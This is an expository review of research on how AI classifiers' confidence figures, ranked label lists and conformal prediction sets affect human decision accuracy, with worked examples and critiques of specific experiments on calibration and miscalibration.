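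The experiment also offers weak evidence that confidence figures persuade people to switch to the model's label. After adjusting for people's first answers, age and other factors, Cao and colleagues estimated that the odds of switching were 2.5 to 4.2 times as high with a confidence figure as without one. Only the estimate for the calibrated percentage was significant by itself, and the overall effect of the display was not significant (p = 0.10). However, all three estimates were in the same direction as the effect of the false "50%" in the hotel-review experiment.

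The frequencies "5 out of 10" and "51 out of the 72" both made people respond more to a low number. The hotel-review experiment is the cleaner test of wording because the number stayed the same and participants read the frequency after the percentage. However, its figures were false and described the model's overall accuracy.

### Numbers, colours and bars

A designer can also replace figures with words. Cabitza's team labelled an AI's confidence "high", "medium" or "low" because researchers disagree about how to interpret a percentage. Some have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. With labels, users don't have to make that judgement, but they can't see differences within each category. Colour categories have the same drawback. In an experiment with emails by Markus and colleagues, two options both had yellow lights even though one was 14 points ahead of the other.

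*Trusting AI* (2025) compared size, colour saturation and transparency as ways to show probability. The 147 participants saw scenes from simple games, first with a plain prediction from what they believed was an AI, then with its uncertainty drawn in. In scenes from Pac-Man, for example, the first version showed only a ghost's most likely path, while the second showed up to four paths, with thicker arrows for more likely ones. The second version was in effect a probability breakdown without numbers.

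| Visual code | Game | Decisions changed after uncertainty appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Pac-Man | 24% |
| Colour saturation | Penalty kicks | 56% |
| Transparency | Minesweeper | 11% |

These figures are weak evidence about the codes, because each code appeared in only one game. People may change their minds more about where to aim a penalty kick than about which square hides a mine, regardless of how the probabilities are drawn. Participants also saw each plain scene first, so some may have changed their answer because they had a second look. The researchers recorded changes of decision, trust and confidence, but not whether the new decisions were better.

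*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it presented the same information on the same task in two forms. Participants saw a forecast and the forecaster's confidence in it, either as text or with small symbols, and decided whether to turn something off. Low confidence made people more cautious at a risk of 25% and less cautious at 50% and 75%. Whether they saw text or symbols had no meaningful effect on their decisions. Like the comparison of needles with dotplots, this suggests that people can get a simple quantity from several kinds of picture.

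The type of chart may matter more when the decision depends on the shape of a distribution. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus, and performed most consistently with dotplots. People catching a bus need to know how likely it is to come unusually early, which an average arrival time doesn't show. A dotplot has no such advantage when people are choosing between two labels, because they need only one probability.

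Bars are the most familiar way to draw a breakdown, and people seem comfortable with them. In interviews for *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), participants understood simple, familiar charts more quickly than unusual ones, and one praised a bar chart of disease risk for "showing exactly what you asked". However, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a known bias in which people consider values inside a bar more probable than values the same distance above its top. It recommends filling the rest of each bar's height with a second colour, which can reduce the bias according to earlier research. In the same paper, heatmaps and bar charts with identical information gave people different impressions of how predictable a system was. Those charts explained a model's predictions and did not show label probabilities, so the result is only a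 reason to test whether colours and bars also give different impressions in a breakdown.

The amount of detail may matter as well as how it is drawn. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) compared moderate and high amounts of uncertainty information. Both gave people a more accurate idea of how the system worked, but the high amount did not make the system seem more transparent. The moderate amount helped people most to rely on the AI appropriately.

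## Shorter breakdowns: fixed lists and prediction sets

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers, has 1,000 possible labels. A breakdown with 1,000 rows is too long to read, and for any one picture nearly all the rows would show a probability close to zero, so designers have to shorten the list. They can use a top-k list, which always shows the same number of labels, such as the ten most likely, or a prediction set, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build prediction sets, lets designers choose how often the set should contain the true label.

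### Building a prediction set

The standard method for building prediction sets, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, requires labelled cases that were not in the model's training data. Suppose a designer has nine of these calibration cases and wants the sets to contain the true label 80% of the time.

1. Score each calibration case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label, so a high score means that the truth took the model by surprise. Say the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
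2. Find the threshold. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by the target rate and round up: (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70.
3. For each new case, keep every label that scores 0.70 or less, which here means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

| Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Wolf 90%, husky 7%, fox 3% | wolf |
| Wolf 55%, husky 33%, fox 12% | wolf, husky |
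| Wolf 36%, husky 33%, fox 31% | wolf, husky, fox |

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being one of the eight lowest, in which case the true label is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model reaches the target with longer sets.

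Several of the experiments below used a more elaborate score called RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets). To score a label, RAPS adds up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it and a random fraction of the label's own. It then adds a penalty if the label is far down the ranking, to keep the sets short.

### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the rate at which sets contain the true label, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If half of all photographs are clear and half are blurred, an 80% guarantee allows 95% coverage on the clear ones and 65% on the blurred ones. Someone looking at a blurred photograph would be wrong to think its set has an 80% chance of containing the true label. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, and that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe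 the guarantee as "personalized".

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. Coverage with any one set will be a little above or below the target, and halving the typical gap takes about four times as many cases. If new cases differ from the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer holds.

A set also leaves out most of the breakdown. A user who sees "wolf, husky" can't tell that the model gave one label 55% and the other 33%. Unless the designer adds ranks or probabilities, the only sign of uncertainty is the length of the list.

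### One label against ten

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested both ways of shortening a breakdown. They split 600 people evenly among four conditions: no help, the top label with its probability, the ten most likely labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set built for 95% coverage. The set listed its labels from most to least likely, without probabilities. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet pictures and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. They could choose any of the 1,000 labels, using a search box or a tree of categories.

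Four of each person's 16 pictures were ordinary. The other 12 were out-of-distribution pictures, which the researchers made by adding heavy blur, snow or frost to ordinary ones. Half of each kind were "easy" and half "hard", depending on how much probability the model gave the true label. The cutoff works out at about 49%, so the model's top label was right for every easy picture in the experiment. It was almost always wrong for the hard altered pictures.

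The table shows people's estimated accuracy with each display. The figures in brackets are the share of pictures for which the display contained the true label.

| Pictures | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Altered, easy | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
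| Altered, hard, longer sets | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

Comparing the top label with the top ten nearly isolates the effect of adding runners-up, because both displays show a probability for the top label. Over all 16 pictures, adding runners-up made almost no difference. People were right 63% of the time with one label, 64% with ten, and 41% without help.

That near-tie combines large effects in opposite directions. When the top ten labels included the answer for 60% of the hard altered pictures, people who saw all ten were 19 points more accurate than people who saw one. When the top ten included it for only 20%, they were 11 points less accurate. People with no help were right on about 52% of this last group, so seeing ten labels seems to have lowered accuracy by about 22 points.

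Seeing ten plausible labels probably discourages people from looking further. About 60% of those who saw one label said they had used the category tree to find a better match, compared with about a quarter of those who saw ten labels or a prediction set. On the ordinary pictures, 95% of the people who saw ten labels took every answer from the list, while only 39% of those who saw one label always accepted it. When people who saw ten labels got an ordinary picture wrong, the correct label was still in the list about 80% of the time.

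The researchers sorted pictures by how well the model did, so the table also gives rough estimates of agreement and error recovery. On the easy altered pictures, where the model was always right, showing ten labels lowered agreement by about four points, which could be chance. On the hard altered pictures with shorter sets, where the model was always wrong, showing ten labels raised error recovery from 17% to 36%. If both effects held generally, the longer list would raise accuracy if the model was right less than about 83% of the time. But the gain in error recovery depends on how often the list contains the answer when the top label is wrong, and the last row of the table shows no gain.

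### Sets on ordinary and altered pictures

People who saw prediction sets were right 66% of the time overall, slightly more than with either of the other displays. The sets did worst when the model was right. On the easy altered pictures, people who saw sets were about ten percentage points less accurate than people who saw the top label, and the 95% intervals do not overlap.

On these pictures, both the prediction sets and the top ten always contained the right label, so a missing answer cannot explain why people did worse with the sets. The sets were also shorter, with about five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities in the top ten may have helped people find the right label. If so, a short ranked list without probabilities is a poor substitute for a longer list with them.

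On the hard altered pictures, people did better with prediction sets than with the other two displays, even though the sets averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other. But people given the longer sets did no better than people without help.

This advantage may also be smaller in practice, because the selection of pictures in the experiment favoured the sets. The guarantee does not apply to altered pictures, and the sets contained the true label for only about 80% of all pictures with these kinds of damage, compared with 95% of the altered pictures in the experiment. The top ten contained it about 70% of the time in both cases.

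On hard ordinary pictures, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were shorter (eight labels on average) and 52.8% when they were longer (about 51). Zhang and colleagues think that long sets take too much effort to read. That is plausible, but the two groups contained different pictures, with only ten in each. Among the hard altered pictures, people with no help were right about 24% of the time in one group and 52% in the other, so the choice of pictures matters a great deal. The intervals account for differences between participants but not between pictures.

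Wrong suggestions also sometimes helped by bringing people's answers closer to the true label. The researchers measured this by counting the steps between the two in the category tree. For hard ordinary pictures with shorter sets, answers averaged 2.4 steps from the true label without help, 1.8 with either the top label or the top ten, and 1.5 with a set. People who saw only the top label were about as accurate on these pictures as people without help, but their answers were closer to the true label.

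After the last picture, participants said how much they would pay to have the same display for another round. The averages were $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the set. Compared with no help, the displays had raised earnings by $0.86, $0.88 and $0.98. People valued each display at roughly twice what it had added to their earnings and gave all three similar values, so asking users which display they find most valuable is unlikely to reveal which one works best.

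### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They used three tasks. In the first, people saw a photograph of an everyday object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. In the second, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they decided which of 20 types, such as politician or sports team, a name in a sentence belonged to.

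For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a RAPS prediction set. The researchers measured how often the top three contained the true label, then built the RAPS sets to contain it equally often. They didn't show ranks or probabilities with either list. Everyone had 20 practice trials and learned the correct answer after each response.

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with the top three. The next table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation between people. The 3.7-percentage-point difference for emotions is a d of about 0.4.

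| Task | Average set size | Model's top label right | Accuracy, sets over no help | Accuracy, sets over top three | Response time, sets and top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 83.3% | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 (p = 0.01) | d = 0.2 (p = 0.2) |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 67.2% | d = 1.0 | d = 0.4 (p = 0.02) | d = 0.1 (p = 0.5) |
| Names | 1.82 | 91.1% | d = 1.0 | d = 0.7 (p < 0.001) | d = 0.9 (p < 0.001) |

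Sets made people clearly faster only on the names task. On the emotions task, the group without help was fastest, perhaps because reading a list takes extra time. The p-values for accuracy come from one-sided tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. All three would still be below 0.05 if doubled.

Cresswell and colleagues found that most of the benefit of prediction sets over the other displays came from sets with a single label, which appeared when the model was sure enough of one answer. The top three always included at least two wrong labels, however sure the model was. In a follow-up on emotions, the researchers made the sets longer (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49) without changing the model, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given length in both versions, but the version with longer sets had fewer single-label sets.

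On the object task, a more accurate model also helped people who saw sets much more than people who saw the top three labels. The researchers compared two models whose top labels were right 61.1% and 83.3% of the time. Sets shrink as a model becomes more confident, but a list of three stays the same length.

Much of this experiment's evidence for sets is therefore evidence for showing a single label when the model is confident. No group saw a single label every time, but the model's accuracy on its own suggests that such a group might have done well. On the emotions task, people who always copied the model's top label would have been right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people were with sets. The model was also more accurate than people with sets on the names task. But people who saw several labels couldn't copy the top one, because the screen didn't show which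 it was.

The on-screen wording may have misled people about the guarantee. In the emotions task, it read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels shown, regardless of how many there were. The 92% was an average over all comments, so it was not guaranteed for any individual comment. People chose an answer from the set in 92% of the emotion trials and 95% of the object trials, almost exactly the stated rates.

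### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared sets with a list of ten ranked labels and their probabilities, from which users could learn more about the model's uncertainty than they could from the set. The list that Cresswell and colleagues used had only three names, with no indication of uncertainty. Someone who sees "wolf 90%, husky 7%, fox 3%" can tell that only the first label deserves much attention. They couldn't tell this from "fox, husky, wolf", so a set containing only "wolf" would give them new information.

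Length also matters. Sets averaged fewer than three labels in all three of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, so they were shorter than the list they were compared with. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, sets often had many more than ten labels. Cresswell and colleagues also matched the coverage of their two lists, so sets could not outperform the other list by containing the answer more often, as they did on Zhang and colleagues' hard altered pictures.

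The results are consistent if people benefit from knowing how sure the model is and are slowed or confused by extra wrong labels. A short set works better than a longer list that gives no sign of the model's confidence, but it can do worse than a list with probabilities. Neither experiment tested a set with probabilities beside its labels. That is the obvious display to test next because it would combine the two advantages.

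### What extra wrong labels do

The most direct earlier comparison of a prediction set with a single label was very small. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 15 people saw the model's top label and another 15 saw a RAPS set for each of the same 18 small photographs. Each photograph could belong to any of 100 categories.

| | Top label | Prediction set |
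|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

People liked the sets better but were no more accurate with them. With so few participants, the study does not rule out an accuracy advantage of up to about seven percentage points for either display. The choice of photographs should have favoured the sets, because the researchers picked six of the 18 photographs because the top label was wrong and the set contained the right one. The paper's accuracy figures do not support the claim in its abstract that sets improve the performance of the human-AI team.

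A second experiment by Babbar and colleagues shows the effect of extra labels more clearly. Sixty people labelled 15 photographs. For 12 of them, both groups saw sets that contained the true label, but one group's sets were shorter. The group with shorter sets was right 88% of the time and the other group 81% (p = 0.058). People with the longer sets picked a wrong label from the set for 19% of these photographs, compared with 6% for the other group.

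For the other three photographs, one group saw sets that contained only wrong labels, while the other group saw no suggestions. People who saw the sets chose a label from them 93% of the time. A set can therefore mislead people just as a wrong top label can, and a long set may look more authoritative because it seems to cover every possibility.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, confirmed the effect of length on a much larger scale. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy photographs into the same sixteen categories as in the experiment with green shades. Different people saw sets of different lengths for the same photograph, so the effect of length could be separated from the difficulty of the photograph. When the set contained the true label, people were more likely to choose it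 from a shorter set, except on photographs so easy that nearly everyone was right.

### The best use of a set is unclear

Accurate probabilities show a user with no other information which action is best. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set offers no such guidance, because it doesn't show which of its labels are more credible. Suppose a doctor initially gives eczema a probability of 1/2, psoriasis 1/3 and melanoma 1/6. The model then produces the set "psoriasis, melanoma", with a coverage of 95%. The doctor could reasonably respond in several ways:

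- She could give the two listed conditions 95% between them and divide it according to her original opinion, which puts psoriasis at 63%, melanoma at 32% and eczema at 5%.
- She could ignore her original opinion and treat the two listed conditions as equally likely.
- She could prepare for the worst condition in the set and refer the patient for suspected melanoma.

The first response applies an average coverage rate to a single case, so it is not a correct way to update a belief, though it looks like one. To update properly, the doctor would need to know how often each condition had been correct when the model produced exactly this set. Even with only ten labels, there are 1,023 possible non-empty sets, so she would rarely have seen enough examples. The third response is best for a user who wants to limit the damage in the worst case, but many users would rather be right as often as possible.

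People use sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of those who saw sets said they looked at the model's suggestions first and then judged them. About 23% formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was on the list.

The best length for a set depends on how people use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated users who label photographs of plants and animals. The first always recognises the true label if it is in the set, so this user's accuracy equals the coverage. The second picks from the set at random. If a designer can offer either five labels with 90% coverage or two labels with 80% coverage, the first user would be right 90% of the time with the longer sets and 80% with the shorter ones. The second would be right 18% of the time with the longer sets (0.90 ÷ 5) and 40% with the shorter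 ones (0.80 ÷ 2). Real users fall somewhere between these extremes, and a designer who fixes the coverage at 95% by convention does not take their position into account.

This is a stronger argument against treating coverage as the measure of a good set than against sets themselves, since people don't use probabilities ideally either. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers find out which strategies people follow by comparing people's results with the results each strategy would produce.

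### Restricting people to the set

Forbidding answers from outside the set removes some of the uncertainty. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, some people had to choose a label from the set, while others could select "Other" and then any of the remaining labels. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. People restricted to the set did better than those who could leave it at every coverage level that gave competitive results.

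Choosing a label outside the set can help only when the set is wrong. The researchers found that people who were free to do this got fewer cases right by leaving a wrong set than they got wrong when the set contained the answer. This explains only part of the difference, because some of those errors must have come from choosing the wrong label within the set, which the restriction does not prevent.

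Under the restriction, a person can be right only if the set contains the true label, so

accuracy = coverage × share of those cases in which the person picks the true label

Higher coverage means longer sets, which make the choice harder. With invented figures, the trade-off might look like this:

| Coverage | Picks the true label when it is there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | 82% |
| 92% | 94% | 86% |
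| 80% | 99% | 79% |

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best coverage by trying different levels on successive users. To reduce the number of trials, they assume that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Each answer then gives information about many coverage levels. Users were more accurate with the resulting sets than with sets from an earlier method, which relied on a mathematical model of how people choose.

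Other researchers have changed which labels go into the set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes earlier work that built sets with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time. In that work, people were more accurate with these sets than with standard conformal sets.

The restriction can make people answer wrongly when they would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. If the set omits the true label in 10% of cases, and people would have answered 40% of those correctly by themselves, the system turns a right answer into a wrong one in 4% of all cases. They developed a way to keep this rate below a limit that the designer chooses. Using answers from two experiments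 with people, they found that a stricter limit can lower average accuracy. A hospital might still choose a strict limit, because doctors could reasonably object to software that stopped them from entering a correct diagnosis.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the restriction from labels to actions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. Players repeatedly chose which burning square of a map to deal with, and the system faded out the squares it did not let them choose.

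The system decides which squares to allow by comparing an AI agent's scores for the possible actions. It rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst 0, then keeps every action within a chosen distance of the best. At a distance of 0.2, for example, scores of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 leave two actions. The player therefore decides between actions when several score close to the best, and has little or no choice when one is far ahead. The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, which makes it easier to search for the distance that gives players the best results.

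With this help, players scored about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone, even though the agent was far better than unaided players. Straitouri and colleagues showed that people can improve on a stronger AI's performance if they choose only among options that it rates almost equally. But these comparisons with people alone and the AI alone don't show whether players would have done as well if they had received the same options as optional advice.

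## When the displayed probabilities are wrong

A prediction set can meet its coverage target even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a screen that shows the probabilities exposes users to their errors. If users believe the numbers, they may rely on the model too much when it is overconfident and too little when it is underconfident.

Suppose a person is right about 70% of the time on some kind of photograph, and the model is right 60% of the time. When the two disagree, the person should keep their own answer, but if the screen shows 80%, they will probably follow the model. If the model is right 80% of the time and the screen shows 60%, they should follow it but will probably ignore it. A wrong number does no harm if it is on the same side of 70% as the model's real accuracy, such as 95% when the model is right 80% of the time.

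In a breakdown, the error also affects the runners-up. One way for a network to become overconfident is for all its scores to be too large before the softmax step. The next table starts from correct probabilities, then doubles or halves every score:

| | Top label | Runner-up | Third label | Odds of top label over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 29% | 7% | 2.25 to 1 |
| Overconfident (scores doubled) | 83% | 16% | 1% | 5 to 1 |
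| Underconfident (scores halved) | 50% | 33% | 17% | 1.5 to 1 |

Suppose a user has ruled out the third label and thinks the runner-up is three times as likely as the top label. By the combination formula, the correct breakdown puts the runner-up ahead by 1.3 to 1, but the overconfident one puts the top label ahead by 1.7 to 1. If the user instead thinks the runner-up is only twice as likely, they should choose the top label, but the underconfident breakdown puts the runner-up ahead.

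### Calibration is not the same as separation

In their experiment with coloured dots, Li and Steyvers varied how well an AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this property metacognitive sensitivity, and "separation" is a simpler name for it. A model can have good calibration without separation, or the reverse. Here are two models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

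| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on its 30 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 28 points |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 50% (all ties) | 100% |

Model A's confidence never helps a user decide which answers to doubt, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who learns that its "90%" means "wrong" can catch every mistake. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time, whether or not the model is right. If they take the numbers at face value, they will follow either model every time and be right 70% of the time. If they learn what Model B's numbers mean, they will follow it on the 70 answers in every 100 that are right and get 60% of the other 30 right themselves, for a total of 88%.

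A designer could repair Model B by relabelling its two confidence levels as 100% and 0%, but no relabelling would help Model A. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out that recalibrating a model after training can often fix poor calibration, while better separation usually requires changes to the model's design or training.

Their paper also calculates how much separation is worth to an ideal user. This user has a cutoff, the confidence level at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as they are. They keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is below the cutoff and follow the AI when it is above. If the user is equally sure of all their own answers, then

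combined accuracy = own accuracy × share of cases below the cutoff + share of cases in which the AI is above the cutoff and right

The next table applies this to a person who is right 55% of the time and to two of the AI assistants from the dot experiment:

| AI accuracy | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence | Cases below the cutoff | Cases above the cutoff and right | Combined accuracy |
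|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 76% | 29% | 55% | 71% |
| 55% | 99% | 46% | 52% | 77% |

Participants using these two assistants were right 69% and 78% of the time, close to the predicted rates. The less accurate assistant has no advantage for a person who is only guessing, because that person should always follow the AI, however unsure it is.

Calibration doesn't appear in the formula, because the ideal user already knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level. Calibration matters in practice because real users may not know this and may assume the displayed probabilities are accurate.

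Separation also varies between real systems. Li and Steyvers analysed 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension test, using the probabilities of the answer options as confidence. More accurate models usually had better separation (a correlation of 0.84), but some models with low accuracy also had good separation.

### Confidence that contradicts the answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Cabitza and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion from a supposed AI with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that ten were right. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

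The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the other five had suggestions with medium confidence.

| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence contradicted correctness |
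|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the suggestion | +20 points | +2 points |
| First answer right, suggestion wrong: odds ratio for a wrong final answer | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| First answer wrong, suggestion right: odds ratio for a wrong final answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The odds ratios compare wrong final answers with right ones, so a value below 1 means people more often ended up right. The biggest change is in the last row. When a correct suggestion came with low confidence, most people whose first answer was wrong failed to correct it.

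Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence didn't fit the answer. A simpler explanation is that they believed the confidence labels. When a suggestion is wrong, the "miscalibrated" puzzles are also the "high confidence" ones, so the paper reports the same odds ratio, 0.46, for both. Likewise, the "calibrated" puzzles are the "low confidence" ones, and both have an odds ratio of 0.14. People who follow high-confidence advice and distrust low-confidence advice would produce this whole pattern without noticing any mismatch.

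The definition of calibration is also unusual because it applies to each suggestion separately. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, but every one of them would count as miscalibrated under this definition. The experiment is closer to a test of separation, meaning whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Separation was perfect in one set of puzzles and reversed in the other. Verbal labels such as "Highly confident" also don't specify how often the AI should be right, so no one can calculate a calibration error from them.

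Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same suggestions and labels, so the study compares eight particular puzzles with seven others. Good suggestions may have been easier to recognise in some puzzles than in others, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The confidence intervals, 18 to 23 points for one set and 0 to 4 for the other, account for differences between people but not between puzzles. People who can rarely solve a puzzle alone also gain mainly from correct suggestions, so a set with more correct suggestions would have raised accuracy more, whatever the labels. A stronger test would show half of the participants "high" and the other half "low" beside the same suggestion.

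### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and chose again. The researchers varied the percentages between groups. Participants had ten practice photographs, then 30 that counted, and never learned whether they were right.

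The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people. Its confidence averaged 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the well-calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group, and individual figures stayed within 15 points of the average. The published switching rates make it possible to split each group's change in accuracy into the points gained from correct advice and the points lost, nearly all of which must come from wrong advice:

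| Average confidence | Disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer | Gained from correct advice | Lost | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 11.7 points | 5.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 18.9 points | 7.0 points | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 18.7 points | 11.5 points | 7.2 points |

Overconfident probabilities increased the losses from wrong advice without increasing the gains from correct advice. Underconfident probabilities reduced the losses slightly and the gains much more. An error of ten points removed 45% of the AI's benefit when the probabilities were too low and 39% when they were too high. People judged about 65% of these photographs correctly without help and about 77% with well-calibrated probabilities, which was better than the AI alone.

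After the practice photographs, only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident AI correctly described its confidence. Most of the others thought it was about right.

### Telling users about the miscalibration

A designer who can't correct the probabilities might warn people about them. Li and colleagues tested this with another 126 people, who read before the practice photographs that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the correct answer after each practice photograph, and saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own at the end.

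| Average confidence | Recognised the problem: no support, with support | Gained from correct advice, with support | Lost, with support | Net gain: no support, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29%, 76% | 13.8 points | 6.8 points | 6.5, 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | 19.1 points | 6.6 points | 11.9, 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26%, 74% | 13.7 points | 5.7 points | 7.2, 8.0 points |

With the warning, most people understood what was wrong with the numbers. For the overconfident AI, the warning also cut the losses from 11.5 to 5.7 points. But people became warier of its correct advice too, and the gains fell from 18.7 to 13.7 points, so accuracy hardly improved.

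People who were warned that the AI was underconfident had reason to follow it more, because it was right more often than its confidence implied. They did not follow it significantly more, and they trusted its predictions less than people who had received no warning. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and hesitation as a lack of skill.

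The wording of the warnings may have contributed. The example for the overconfident AI described a system that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, whereas the real gap was only 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from every figure would have ended up with underconfident figures. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. The researchers ran the two experiments one after the other, so they did not randomly assign participants to receive support.

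Longer experience may work better than a warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people make 50 judgements each. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, judged whether the AI was right, and then learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time.

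| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for numbers that were too high or too low, and eventually did as well as those with the standard AI. But among people shown reversed confidence, 44% still got no more than 12 of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

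Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for how people translate the displayed confidence into their own estimate of the AI's chance of being right:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of displayed confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each piece of feedback. At the start, the average person had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so a displayed 60% felt like a 71% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so the same 60% felt like about 32%. The true chance was about 1%, so people had corrected only part of the error, but enough to reject the answer.

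In some ways, this was easy to learn. The AI's confidence was such a good guide that an ideal observer would have correctly judged whether its answer was right 97% of the time. Participants got immediate feedback, which seldom happens in medicine or lending, and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. In the sixteen-label experiment, the worst classifier's shaded breakdown lowered accuracy even though participants got feedback after every photograph.

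### When distorted confidence helps

These results all support showing accurate numbers, but some researchers argue that accurate numbers are not always the best ones to show, because people don't use them as the theory assumes. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez, 2023) cites several lines of evidence that people have trouble judging from a confidence value when to trust a prediction. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. If people respond too weakly to a number, exaggerating it might bring their behaviour closer to the ideal.

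Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) applied this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale. The closer the pointer was to one end, the more confident they were in that answer. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer again. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

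The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict whether people would move the pointer after seeing the advice, which they did about half the time, and another to predict how far. They then searched for the distortion that would make people most accurate according to these predictions. It had the form

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × log odds of original confidence + β))

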